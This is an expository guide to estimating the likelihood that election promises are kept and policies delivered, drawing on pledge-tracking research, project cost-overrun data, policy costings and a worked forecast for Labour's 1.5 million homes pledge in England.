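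PolitiFact's choice of promises makes it hard to compare presidents. It tracked five times as many promises for Obama as for Trump or Biden, and Obama had eight years to keep them. Many of Obama's promises were also very detailed (Greenberg, 2021, *Trump's term ends with half of his campaign promises unachieved*). Obama kept 48% of his tracked promises and Trump kept 24%, but this doesn't show that Obama was twice as reliable. Trump's first term and Biden's term are easier to compare because each president had four years and about 100 tracked promises, but the result still depends on which promises PolitiFact picked.

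### When a president can act alone

The trackers are most useful for showing which promises fail and why. Greenberg found that Trump did best in his first term on promises he could keep by himself, such as withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. Repealing Obama's health care law required the Senate's approval, and the effort failed when three Republican senators voted against a key step.

Biden's record looks similar. Jacobson and Putterman (2025), in *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?*, report that he used executive orders to rejoin the World Health Organization and to lift Trump's travel bans. Congress did not pass his bill to give nearly 11 million people a path to citizenship. He passed major laws in his first two years, when Democrats controlled both chambers, but little in the next two. Obama also struggled to pass laws after his party lost the House of Representatives in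 2010.

This is consistent with the finding that minority governments do well. A minority government in a parliamentary system can often choose which opposition party to work with on each bill, while a US president whose opponents control Congress has to deal with the same rival party every time.

The courts can block a president who acts without Congress, as the Supreme Court did when Biden tried to forgive student debt. In *Trump said he kept all of his promises. Our MAGA-Meter disagrees*, Sherman and Jacobson (2026) found that nearly a third of Trump's second-term promises had stalled, and they list court rulings among the causes, including one on his tariff powers. The next president can also cancel an executive order on their first day. If a voter asks about a promise that needs only a signature, an assistant should say that it has a high chance of being enacted but may not outlast the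 president.

### How much depends on the counting

Politicians can partly keep a promise in very different ways. Trump promised to cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 15%, and Congress cut it to 21%, 70% of the promised cut. Biden promised a child care tax credit of up to $8,000, and it lasted one year. PolitiFact rated both as compromises, though a parent who was counting on the credit might call that promise broken.

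The share of promises a politician has kept can depend heavily on how partly kept promises are counted. In 2023 WatchDog.MD, a Moldovan organisation that scores politicians' promises, found that the mayor Ion Ceban had fully kept 13% of his promises and partly kept 28%. Counting the partly kept promises in full would give him a rate of 41%. Under a newer method, which gives each promise a score that is usually between 0 and 1, his result was 27%, the same as if each partly kept promise counted as half. An assistant that quotes a rate should therefore say whether it includes partly kept promises.

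The rates also treat every pledge as equally important, which makes governments look better. A study of the Conservatives' 2017 manifesto, described in The Conversation, found that the party kept 69% of its pledges. When the researchers gave more weight to the pledges that mattered more to voters, the figure fell to 48%. Policy Tracker, a volunteer project that included more subjective statements in its assessment of the same manifesto, found that only 29% of the pledges had been fulfilled and another 55% were still in progress when the next election was called.

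Obama also had a lower rate for his most significant promises than for his promises overall. In November 2012, Wogan reported in *Has President Obama kept his campaign promises?* that Obama had kept nine of his 25 most significant promises, or 36%, with five still in the works. Two months later, his rate for all promises was 47%. The promises voters care about are probably harder to keep because they are more ambitious and meet more opposition. Voters are also more likely to ask an assistant about a famous promise than an obscure one, so the assistant's initial estimate should usually be somewhat below the published average.

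Another reason to lower the estimate is that the earlier version of the 12-country study left out governments that lasted less than a year. That makes sense for comparing stable governments, but someone making a forecast before an election doesn't know whether the next government will last that long.

Almost all of this research covers governing parties, while voters often ask about one person. Presidents are the main exception, because journalists track them individually. Thomson and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Tracy Sulkin showing that the issues US congressional candidates emphasise in their campaigns match their later legislative activity. This is evidence that candidates try to follow through, but one legislator can't pass a law alone, so the rates for governing parties would greatly overstate a new member's chances of delivering a national policy.

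The evidence is also thin outside rich, long-established democracies. Bulgaria is the only post-communist country among the 12. Chernykh and Chaisty describe *When Do Political Parties Keep their Election Promises?*, which covers parties that entered Ukraine's parliament between 2007 and 2018, as the first study of election pledges there. Diniz searched Brazilian journals and theses and found no research on campaign promises. Thomson's *Democratic Mandates* (2027) collects newer work, including chapters on Ukraine, India and mayoral elections in Indonesia. An assistant asked about a candidate for mayor in Brazil can use a rate from elsewhere, but it should say so and be much less certain.

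### Why voters expect broken promises

Most people think politicians don't try to keep their promises. In 31 of the 33 countries covered by an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that the politicians they elect try to do so. In a 2019 British survey, fewer than one in three of the 1,435 people who gave an opinion agreed. Researchers call the gap between this belief and the evidence the "pledge paradox".

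One reason is that people remember broken promises better than kept ones. George H. W. Bush's "read my lips: no new taxes" is still famous decades after he broke it, but few people could name a promise he kept. Party loyalty also matters. In a December 2024 poll of 1,251 American adults, reported by Mahoning Matters, 70% of Republicans and 44% of independents said Biden had not kept his promises at all. PolitiFact counted a third of them as fully kept.

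Voters aren't simply wrong, though. If they judge a government by the promises they care about, the 48% figure for the 2017 Conservatives is closer to their experience than the 69% figure. A party can also keep most of its promises and still have lied about one. Pledge research measures what governments did, so it can't show what a candidate believed when making a promise. But it does make it hard to defend the view that parties never try to keep their promises, because parties that didn't try would be unlikely to keep so many that require new laws or spending.

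Thomson and colleagues report that citizens can often tell whether a particular promise was kept, even though most are sceptical about promises in general. So if a voter tells an assistant that a party broke its last pledge on heating bills, the assistant should check that pledge before citing an average rate of kept promises.

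## How often do enacted policies deliver what was promised?

Most large public projects finish late, over budget or both, and programmes that did well in published trials tend to have smaller effects when governments run them. So even though the insulation law is almost certain to pass, tenants could wait years for warmer homes.

### Why adopted programmes stall

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this problem famous with their 1973 book *Implementation*. They studied an attempt by the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. O'Toole (2011) recounts the case in *The EDA in Oakland*. The agency would fund a hangar and a terminal, and a company would lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local leaders seemed to support the plan, and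 there was little conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened in practice.

Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many different bodies had to approve the work, and then they had to stick to what they had agreed. The programme needed 70 agreements in all. If each has the same probability p, and none affects the others, the chance of getting all of them is p⁷⁰:

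0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 0.03

So if everyone involved is 95% likely to say yes each time, the programme still fails 97 times out of 100.

Governments build motorways and pay millions of pensions, though by this reasoning they should hardly ever manage anything complicated. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. In 1982, Bowen had already dropped the assumption that agreements are independent. Officials can also ask again after a refusal. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, allowing a second attempt raises the chance of getting an agreement to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the chance of getting all 70 from 3% to 84%. Officials can also negotiate agreements in packages. With seven packages of ten, and a 95% chance for each package, the chance of getting them all is 0.95⁷, or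 about 70%. Early agreements can also make later ones more likely, because people want to join something that looks certain to go ahead.

Persistence makes a programme more likely to happen eventually, but asking again takes time, so the programme may still miss a pledge's four-year deadline. Officials can also drop the most contentious parts, but then they deliver less than the party promised.

An assistant should multiply the chances only of steps that the policy can't work without. The insulation law can't work until the ministry defines the standard and someone trains enough installers, so the assistant should multiply those two chances. But if 30 councils out of 300 never hire an inspector, the other 270 can still enforce the law. Landlords will most likely insulate only some of the homes, so the assistant should estimate how many.

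Complexity may not fully explain what happened in Oakland either. The economist William Miernyk noted that the agency had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects there by the end of 1972. He thought Oakland was a very difficult target with a low probability of success. If he was right, quicker approvals would have produced buildings but perhaps not many jobs. An assistant that cites a past failure as evidence against a new plan should check whether the old programme was never properly delivered or was delivered and didn't work, because a simpler approval process would help only with delivery.

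### Large projects

Much of the best data on delivery comes from construction and IT. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management, has spent decades collecting the planned and actual costs of large projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They measure overruns after inflation, starting from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. These are some of their results:

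| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Average cost overruns can mislead. IT projects went 73% over budget on average, but fewer than one in five went over by more than half, so a few extreme overruns must be raising the average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a curve to the extreme overruns. For 19 of the 23 project types taken together, each time the ratio of final cost to budget doubles, the number of projects that reach it falls only by roughly half. An average calculated from such data doesn't stabilize as more projects are added, because the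 next extreme overrun can outweigh all the earlier ones. If a candidate promises a new hospital computer system at a stated price, an assistant should give the chance of a large overrun instead of adding 73% to the price.

The other four types, solar farms, wind farms, power lines and pipelines, went over budget by 12% on average, compared with 54% for everything else. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this is because builders of these projects repeat the same unit many times. That is plausible, but they had no independent measure of how repetitive a project is, and the four types they chose were the four with the smallest overruns. Insulating homes is also repetitive work, though old houses vary much more than solar panels.

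These figures are probably too optimistic for campaign promises. Candidates often name a price long before the final investment decision, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect overruns to be significantly larger when measured from an early feasibility study. Their sample probably also contains too many well-run projects, because well-run organisations are more likely to keep good records and share them.

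Very few big projects meet all their targets for cost, time and benefits. In a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that about 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% do both and deliver the expected benefits. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the database behind these figures has more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, going back to 1910. The 0.5% figure is easy to misuse, because a railway that opened a month late would fail this test even though most voters would say the government had delivered it.

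Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, looked at benefits more closely, using 2,062 public investments. They measured benefits mostly in the first year of operation, for example by counting passengers. Rail projects cost 40% more than planned on average and delivered 34% less benefit. A railway with exactly those results would give 0.66 ÷ 1.40 = 0.47, or less than half the promised benefit for each pound spent. Roads did better. They cost 24% more than planned but delivered 96% of the expected benefits, which works out at 0.77. (The newer data put the average overrun for roads at 15%, with more than twice as many roads, so even a base rate from hundreds of cases can change noticeably.)

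Some projects that go over budget are still worth it. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% higher than forecast. But in about 80% of cases, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. Most disappointing projects also don't catch up later. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France opened, it had 45% of the train passengers that planners had forecast for its first year.

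Planners may underestimate costs because they are optimistic or because they want approval. But projects could run over budget even if every planner were honest and unbiased. Suppose a party considers ten railway schemes, and each cost estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The party will probably pick a scheme that looks cheap, and some schemes look cheap only because their estimates are too low. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that such selection may affect their data. Parties presumably choose manifesto plans in much the same way, so an assistant can predict an overrun without accusing anyone of lying.

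### When governments scale up a trial

Candidates also promise tutoring, job training and health campaigns, often because a trial found that something similar worked. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the programme, so they can compare those people with similar people who don't get it.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared trials of "nudges", which are cheap, light-touch measures such as a reminder letter about a vaccination. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average nudge increased the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such ideas inside government, the average increase was 1.4 points. The government trials covered more than 23 million people.

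Most of the gap comes from which trials get published, rather than from government departments watering down good ideas. The journal trials were small, with a median of 484 people in each group that received a nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. Small trials can reliably detect only large effects, and DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial that finds nothing has about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. The journals therefore contain too many trials that found a large effect partly by luck. In the version of the study published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to this selective publication, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. For instance, the journal trials used more face-to-face contact, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

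An assistant therefore shouldn't divide every trial result by six. If a candidate cites a trial, the assistant should ask how many people took part and whether researchers could have left similar trials unpublished. It should discount the result much less if the trial was large and its organisers committed in advance to publishing the result. Nudges are also cheap and simple, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of what happens to a housing programme.

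In poorer countries, who runs a programme does seem to affect how well it works. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that development programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she accounted for the size of the studies. Her data came from 635 evaluations, 474 of which she counted as randomised trials. Collins, in *Generalisability*, summarises how well one study predicted the result of a similar study elsewhere. It got the direction of the effect right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and the predicted size was typically wrong by about 249%. Some of these errors matter less than they sound, because when a programme has almost no effect, a tiny difference can reverse the direction or produce a huge percentage error. Even so, one foreign study is weak evidence that a policy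 will have the effect a politician promises.

Where a study took place may matter less than people think. The development researchers Rachel Glennerster and Mary Ann Bates argue that policymakers are too keen to test every programme in their own area. Quoted in *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, Vivalt agrees, because geography made little or no difference in her data. She adds that the details of implementation do matter. So an assistant should ask who will run the promised programme, and with what staff, before asking whether the trial took place in the same country.

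### Ranking the evidence for one plan

The best evidence about a specific plan is usually what happened when another government carried out the same policy at the same scale. If a neighbouring country has already required every landlord to insulate, its experience would show things that small studies can't, such as whether there were enough installers, whether they raised their prices when demand rose, and whether inspectors carried out inspections. Researchers would still need a comparison, perhaps with owner-occupied homes that the law didn't cover, to separate the law's effect on heating bills from that of gas prices. The neighbouring country's councils may also have had more money, so the results might not carry over.

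A pilot can measure the effect on bills more precisely, particularly if its organisers choose at random which homes to insulate. Suppose that 500 insulated homes use 15% less gas than 500 similar homes without insulation. That would be good evidence that insulation saves gas, but not that the law would. The pilot probably relied on volunteer landlords and the best installers in town, and it was too small to run short of either.

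A projection from a model comes next. The model calculates a policy's effects from assumptions about how people will respond. Economists can model a policy that nobody has tried, and can include effects a pilot would miss, such as lower revenue from energy taxes. But if they assume that every landlord will obey the law, their results can't show whether landlords will. Planners' forecasts of rail passengers are also projections, and in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, actual passenger numbers were a third lower than forecast.

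Expert opinion is useful when there is little other evidence, but it matters which experts the assistant relies on. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect of the government nudges. The median forecast was 4 percentage points, almost three times the true figure of 1.4, perhaps because many forecasters knew the published studies and trusted them too much. The median forecast from people who designed nudges for a living was closer, at 1.95. Similarly, someone who has managed housing inspections may be a better guide to the insulation law than an economist who has only read about insulation.

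Claims by the campaign and its opponents are the weakest evidence because both have a stake in how the promise is judged. The campaign's claims still show what the party is promising and what it has assumed, such as the number of homes each installer can finish in a week, which the assistant can then check. If the party cites a pilot, the assistant should judge the pilot on its merits, even though a politician mentioned it.

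This order has exceptions. A randomised trial with 20,000 homes would be better evidence about energy savings than a badly documented national scheme. An assistant may also need different evidence for each part of a promise. For example, it could use the neighbouring country's experience to judge whether the policy can be delivered, and the trial to judge its effect.

### Independent costings

Some countries have a public body or research institute that estimates the costs and effects of parties' plans. An assistant should look for these estimates early, since they usually come from economists with better data than the assistant can find.

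The Dutch system is especially thorough. The CPB, the government's economic forecasting agency, has analysed party programmes since 1986, though parties can choose whether to take part. It estimates how each party's measures would affect outcomes such as public debt, households' purchasing power and poverty, compared with a baseline in which policy stays the same (CPB, *Charted Choices 2025-2028*).

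The latest edition, CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), covers ten parties that stood in the October 2025 election. The CPB based it on lists of measures that the parties submitted, not on their published manifestos, so an assistant should check that the party submitted the pledge it is judging. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), the CPB estimated that the plans of the VVD, a centre-right party that wanted to freeze social security benefits for two years, would increase the poverty rate from 2.8% to 3.5% by 2030. A VVD member of parliament accepted this and said that the party was "making different choices". Voters could then argue about whether those choices were right without first having to argue about their effect on poverty.

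A Dutch government carries out a compromise between several parties' programmes. After the election, D66, the VVD and the CDA asked the CPB and its environmental counterpart, the PBL, to analyse their coalition agreement. CPB and PBL's *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) projects higher employment in the long run but less income security, and possibly more reliance on unpaid care by family and friends. The analysis is a better guide to what the government will do than any single party's costing, but it came too late to help voters choose.

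CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) advises readers that the direction and relative size of the differences between parties are more informative than the exact results. An assistant should therefore give more weight to the finding that poverty rises under the VVD's plans than to the exact figure of 0.7 points. CPB (2023) also left out measures with a budgetary effect below €200 million. The insulation law might have fallen below that threshold, since landlords would pay for nearly all of it.

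Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office estimates the cost of policy proposals when members of parliament request it. It can keep these estimates confidential before the campaign, which lets a party drop an expensive idea without embarrassment. After each election it publishes the cost of the main parties' commitments, most recently for the May 2025 election.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills in Congress and leaves campaign plans to private groups, so it usually doesn't publish figures for a promise until after the election. In July 2025, it estimated that Trump's main tax and spending law, which included the tax break on tips he had promised, would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

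In Britain, the independent Institute for Fiscal Studies examines whether the parties' tax and spending plans add up. Before the 2024 election, it accused the main parties of a "conspiracy of silence" about the tax rises or spending cuts to come. The new government's first budget, less than four months after the election, raised taxes by about £40 billion.

Costings are hard to check against results. Dutch parties govern in coalitions, so the CPB's estimate for a party's whole programme can't be compared with what happened. American estimates are easier to check because Congress passes some of the bills the CBO costs. In 2010 the CBO expected more than 20 million people to get health insurance through the new online marketplaces by 2016, and roughly half that number did. The CBO also reviews the accuracy of its forecasts for the whole federal budget, but errors in different areas can cancel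 out, so a small error in total spending doesn't show that its estimate for any one policy was accurate.

Critics also object that the models favour some kinds of policy. DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023) reported that a growing number of parties had stopped submitting their plans, arguing that the CPB's models were "neo liberal" and considered only money. It also reported that the leader of the left-wing Socialist Party did not want to argue over a percentage point of economic growth, and that Pieter Omtzigt, then an independent member of parliament, thought the CPB had too much influence on policy. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences complained that nobody could calculate the value of education and science.

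Critics on the right also complain. The Wynia's Week opinion piece *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA* accuses the CPB of helping the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA by assuming the same underlying growth trend for every party. If so, the CPB's estimates would understate both the benefits of a programme that made the economy more productive and the harm from one that damaged it. US supporters of tax cuts make a similar complaint about the CBO, whose standard estimates assume that a bill won't change the size of the economy.

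The CPB applies the same method to every party, so its comparisons are more consistent than the parties' own figures, and it can improve the method. That is a better defence of its model than complaints from both sides, which don't prove neutrality because each side may be right about a different omission. Erasmus Magazine's *New CPB analysis a step forward for education and research* (2025) reports that scientists and students were pleased that the 2025 edition gave more recognition to spending on education and research, though they wanted further changes. NSC and BBB, which had declined to take part in 2023, did so in 2025.

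An assistant that cites a costing should say what the model leaves out and which way that probably biases the result. If a costing ignores the long-term benefits of education, for example, a plan to hire more teachers will look worse than it should. The assistant shouldn't correct for this with a number it made up. It should look for evidence of those benefits and hold that evidence to the same standard as evidence that a tax cut will pay for itself. If a party refused to have the CPB cost its plans, as Geert Wilders's PVV did in 2023, the assistant can't assume that the party's sums are wrong, but it should tell the voter that the CPB hasn't checked them.

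## How can the evidence be combined into an estimate for one promise?

An assistant can estimate a promise's chances by looking up how often similar promises succeeded, then adjusting for what is different about this one. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Restate the promise so that anyone could check it later, with a measure, a place and a deadline.
2. Choose two or three reference classes.
3. Find the base rate in each.
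4. Adjust for the specifics, such as the size of the majority or a shortage of builders.
5. Multiply the chances of the stages the promise can't do without, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.
6. Give a range.
7. Name the events that would change the estimate.

### Starting from similar cases

Beginning with step 4 can lead to a poor estimate, because the details of a plan are more interesting than statistics about other plans and can distract from them. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes writing a textbook for Israeli schools with some colleagues in the 1970s. Each of them guessed how long a complete draft would take, and the guesses ran from a year and a half to two and a half years, but the book took eight. After they had guessed, Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the group's expert on curricula, how similar groups had done.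 Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years, yet his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's.

Kahneman called reasoning from the details of a plan the inside view, and reasoning from the record of similar cases the outside view. The inside view tends to be too optimistic because people can picture only a few of the ways a plan might fail. Base rates from similar cases reflect every kind of failure, including the ones nobody thought of.

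In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to combine the two views. Start from the average for the reference class, and move towards your own guess only as far as such guesses have proved reliable:

estimate = base rate + r × (own guess − base rate)

Here r runs from 0, for worthless guesses, to 1, for perfect ones. Suppose 30% of similar promises succeeded, but the details of this one make 80% seem right. If r is 0.4, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5, or 50%. Kahneman and Tversky meant the formula for quantities such as book sales, so it is only a rough guide for probabilities. It still shows why a persuasive manifesto shouldn't move an estimate far.

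For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts and found that simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, did better than most of the experts. Tetlock and his colleagues later entered forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, where they gave some volunteers less than an hour of training that included finding base rates from comparison classes. Chang, Chen and colleagues report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. It covered other techniques too, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from base rates.

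### When the choice of class decides the answer

The main objection to the outside view is that the choice of reference class can decide the answer. The logician John Venn gave an example in the nineteenth century. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, but neither is enough to decide whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would be better, but there may be too few of them in Madeira to produce any.

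Campaigns can choose whichever statistic suits them. If a British party promises a new railway, its supporters can point out that British governing parties at least partly kept 86% of their pledges, while its opponents can point out that more than a quarter of rail projects went at least 50% over budget. An assistant trying to please either side could also support its answer with a respectable statistic.

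The objection is a good reason not to rely on one reference class, but an assistant that ignored base rates and reasoned from the details alone would have even more freedom to reach the answer it prefers. It should instead use two or three classes and tell the voter how much their base rates differ. The choice of class hardly matters if the rates are 25%, 30% and 35%, but if they are 10% and 80%, the voter should know that the estimate depends heavily on which past cases the assistant judges relevant.

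An assistant shouldn't simply average the classes' base rates, since some may measure a different outcome from the one being judged. The 86% figure includes partly kept pledges, so it is weak evidence about whether a railway will open on time and on budget. The best classes contain cases that faced the same main obstacle as the promise. For the insulation plan that obstacle is enforcement, so earlier duties that councils had to enforce are more relevant than other housing laws. The assistant should choose its classes before looking up their base rates, and choose the same ones whichever party made the promise. It can check that party doesn't affect its choice by running a party-swap test, which means asking about the same plan under another party's name.

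### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a party that will need a coalition partner promises free lunches in every primary school within three years. An assistant puts the chance that the party will press for this in coalition talks at 90%. If it does, the chance that the policy becomes law is 70%, and if it becomes law, the chance that every school has a working kitchen in time is 50%:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32

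Each stage seems to have at least an even chance of success, but the promise has less than a one in three chance of passing them all. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel showed in 1973 that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, so it helps to write out the multiplication.

The result is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier stages have happened. A common mistake is to estimate each stage separately, as if they were independent, and then multiply. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and affects two of the stages:

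| Economy | Law passes | Kitchens ready in time, if the law passes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 80% |
| Weak | 50% | 20% |

The columns average 70% and 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 0.35. But the law is more likely to pass in a strong economy, so if it does pass, the economy is probably strong and the kitchens have a better than even chance. The correct figure for both stages is:

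0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.41

With the 90% from the coalition talks, the promise has a 37% chance instead of 32%. The gap grows with the number of stages, which is one reason the calculation for Oakland's 70 agreements was too pessimistic.

The mistake can also make a promise look too likely. For example, the coalition partner might agree to the lunches only if the party halves the budget. That compromise would get the law passed but leave schools without kitchens, so the chance of delivery after the law passes would be below the average.

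A party can't keep a pledge it never attempted, so published rates of kept promises already include the risk that it won't try. An assistant that starts from one of those rates shouldn't also multiply it by the chance of an attempt, because that would count the same risk twice.

An assistant can turn a single figure into a range by looking at how wrong similar forecasts have been. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official economic forecaster, does this for the government's budget rules. The central forecast in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) is that the government will meet its main rule with £15 billion to spare. But since 2010, half of the OBR's forecasts of borrowing three years ahead have missed by £34 billion or more, and the OBR puts the chance of meeting the rule at 56%. An assistant that read "on course to meet the rule" as "very likely" would greatly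 overstate that chance.

### A worked case: 1.5 million homes

Before the July 2024 general election, Labour promised "1.5 million new homes over the next parliament". Suppose a voter had asked an assistant that June whether this was realistic.

The promise left several terms undefined. Full Fact's *Is the government on track to deliver 1.5 million new homes?* (2024) reports that the housing minister at first suggested the target referred to homes that builders had started. The government later settled on "net additional dwellings", which means new homes plus conversions and changes of use, minus demolitions, and confirmed that the target covers only England. The parliament can last until the summer of 2029. Even a Labour MP got the pledge wrong, and in November 2026 corrected a claim that all 1.5 million would be social homes, according to Full Fact's *Labour MP corrects record after claiming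 government promised to build 1.5 million* (2026).

The choice of measure matters. In 2025-26 England gained 203,690 homes on the government's measure, but only 186,640 of them were new buildings, according to the housing ministry's annual release (MHCLG, *Housing supply*, 2026). Over five years, a gap of that size would add up to about 85,000 homes. In June 2024 an assistant would have had to pick a measure and tell the voter which one it had used.

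It could then have used three reference classes:

| Reference class | Base rate |
|---|---|
| Pledges by British governing parties | 86% at least partly kept |
| Earlier targets to raise housebuilding far above its current rate | 1 of 3 met |
| Separate five-year periods in the 30 years to 2022-23 | 0 of 6 reached 1.5 million homes |

The first class is the largest but the least useful. Its 86% figure includes partly kept promises, and a government that built a million homes would have partly kept this one, so the figure is almost no help in estimating the chance that it builds 1.5 million.

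The second class is small, and its results are mixed. In 1951 the Conservatives promised 300,000 houses a year and reached that number in 1953, with councils building most of them. In 2007 Gordon Brown's Labour government aimed for 240,000 a year in England by 2016, but it lost office in 2010, and the figure for 2015-16 was 195,530. In 2017 the Conservatives set a target of 300,000 a year by the mid-2020s. MHCLG's *Housing supply* (2025) shows a peak of 248,590 in 2019-20 and a fall to 208,600 by 2024-25.

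The Conservatives' 2019 manifesto also promised at least a million more homes over the parliament, and the party kept that promise. The parliament's four full financial years produced 907,910 homes, and the months on either side took the total past a million. The party met this target but missed its other one, in the same years and with the same builders, because a million homes required only about the existing pace. Adding this promise to the class would raise the base rate from one in three to two in four, but it wouldn't be a fair comparison with Labour's, which would require an average of 300,000 homes a year. BBC's *Housebuilding plans forecast to boost economy by £6.8bn* includes a chart going back to 1992 in which no year reaches that pace.

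The third class comes from the same official figures. The best five-year total, from 2018-19 to 2022-23, was 1.18 million. A base rate of zero from six cases doesn't mean success is impossible. One standard correction, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, giving (0 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or about 13%.

The two relevant classes therefore gave 13% and 33%. Some details favoured Labour. It was heading for a large majority, and it planned to restore compulsory housing targets for councils, which the Conservatives had made advisory in December 2023. Other details were worse. Private companies build most English homes and try not to build faster than they can sell, and mortgage rates were high. Planning reform also takes years to produce houses, so the early years were likely to fall short, and the later ones would have to make up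 for it. Two years at 220,000, for instance, would leave 353,000 a year to build in the other three. An assistant might reasonably have put the chance of delivery at 10%, and the chances that Labour would attempt the reforms and then enact them at 95% each:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.09

So the assistant could have told the voter "about 9%, probably between 3% and 20%", and added that Labour was much more likely to reach a million, with a chance of perhaps 75%. Anyone who works this out now knows how the first two years went, and that hindsight may make these figures look better than those an assistant would have produced at the time.

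### The same promise in December 2026

Two of the three stages have now happened, so their chances rise to 100% and the estimate depends only on the third, delivery. The government made councils' targets compulsory again in December 2024, and its Planning and Infrastructure Act became law a year later. An unofficial tracker, *1.5 Million New Homes in England This Parliament*, noted in April 2026 that most of the act's provisions still needed further regulations.

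The ministry's quarterly release for the spring, also titled MHCLG's *Housing supply* (2026), gives an estimate of 437,900 homes between 9 July 2024 and 20 September 2026. For the months after March 2025, the ministry worked this out from the energy certificates that new homes receive. Its full count for 2025-26, published in November, was 6,790 higher than the estimate from certificates, which brings the total to about 445,000. That leaves 1,055,000 homes to add in about 2.8 years, if the parliament runs its full term:

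1,055,000 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 377,000 a year

This is 85% more than England managed in 2025-26, and about 50% more than the record. In the fastest recovery in the official figures, the yearly number rose by 57% in the three years after 2013-14. If housebuilding had started to recover at that speed in September 2026, the total for the parliament would be only about 1.2 million.

Completions are unlikely to rise much soon, because builders are starting homes about as fast as they are finishing them. Builders started 35,910 homes in the second quarter of 2026, and *England housebuilding* (2026), from the building-cost data company BCIS, puts completions in the same quarter at 35,800. Starts were 20% higher than a year earlier, but the ministry attributes part of the recent increase to reforms at the regulator for tall buildings.

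The latest independent forecast is also well short of the target. The OBR expects the UK housing stock to grow by about 220,000 homes in both 2026-27 and 2027-28, with annual growth then rising gradually to 260,000 in 2030-31. The target covers only England, which accounted for about 89% of the UK total in 2025-26. Applying that share, and assuming a steady rise after 2027-28, gives England about 1.01 million homes by July 2029.

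Others have reached similar figures. BCIS calculates that at the current pace the government would miss its target by more than 500,000 homes. Brundrett (2026), in *CIH warns 1.5m homes target on course to be missed*, reports that the Chartered Institute of Housing, a professional body, expects a shortfall of 500,000. An assistant shouldn't treat the three forecasts as independent evidence, because they all rely heavily on the same official counts.

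The OBR could be wrong, and its housing forecasts have changed a lot. In November 2025 it expected 305,000 additions in 2029-30, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025). By March 2026 it had pushed that level back to 2030-31, according to Housing Today, and in October it cut that year's figure to 260,000. In total, the October forecast had 190,000 fewer homes than the March one. To reach 1.5 million, England would need about 490,000 more homes than the OBR's October figures imply, so the forecast would have to be too low by more than twice the 190,000 cut, and in less time.

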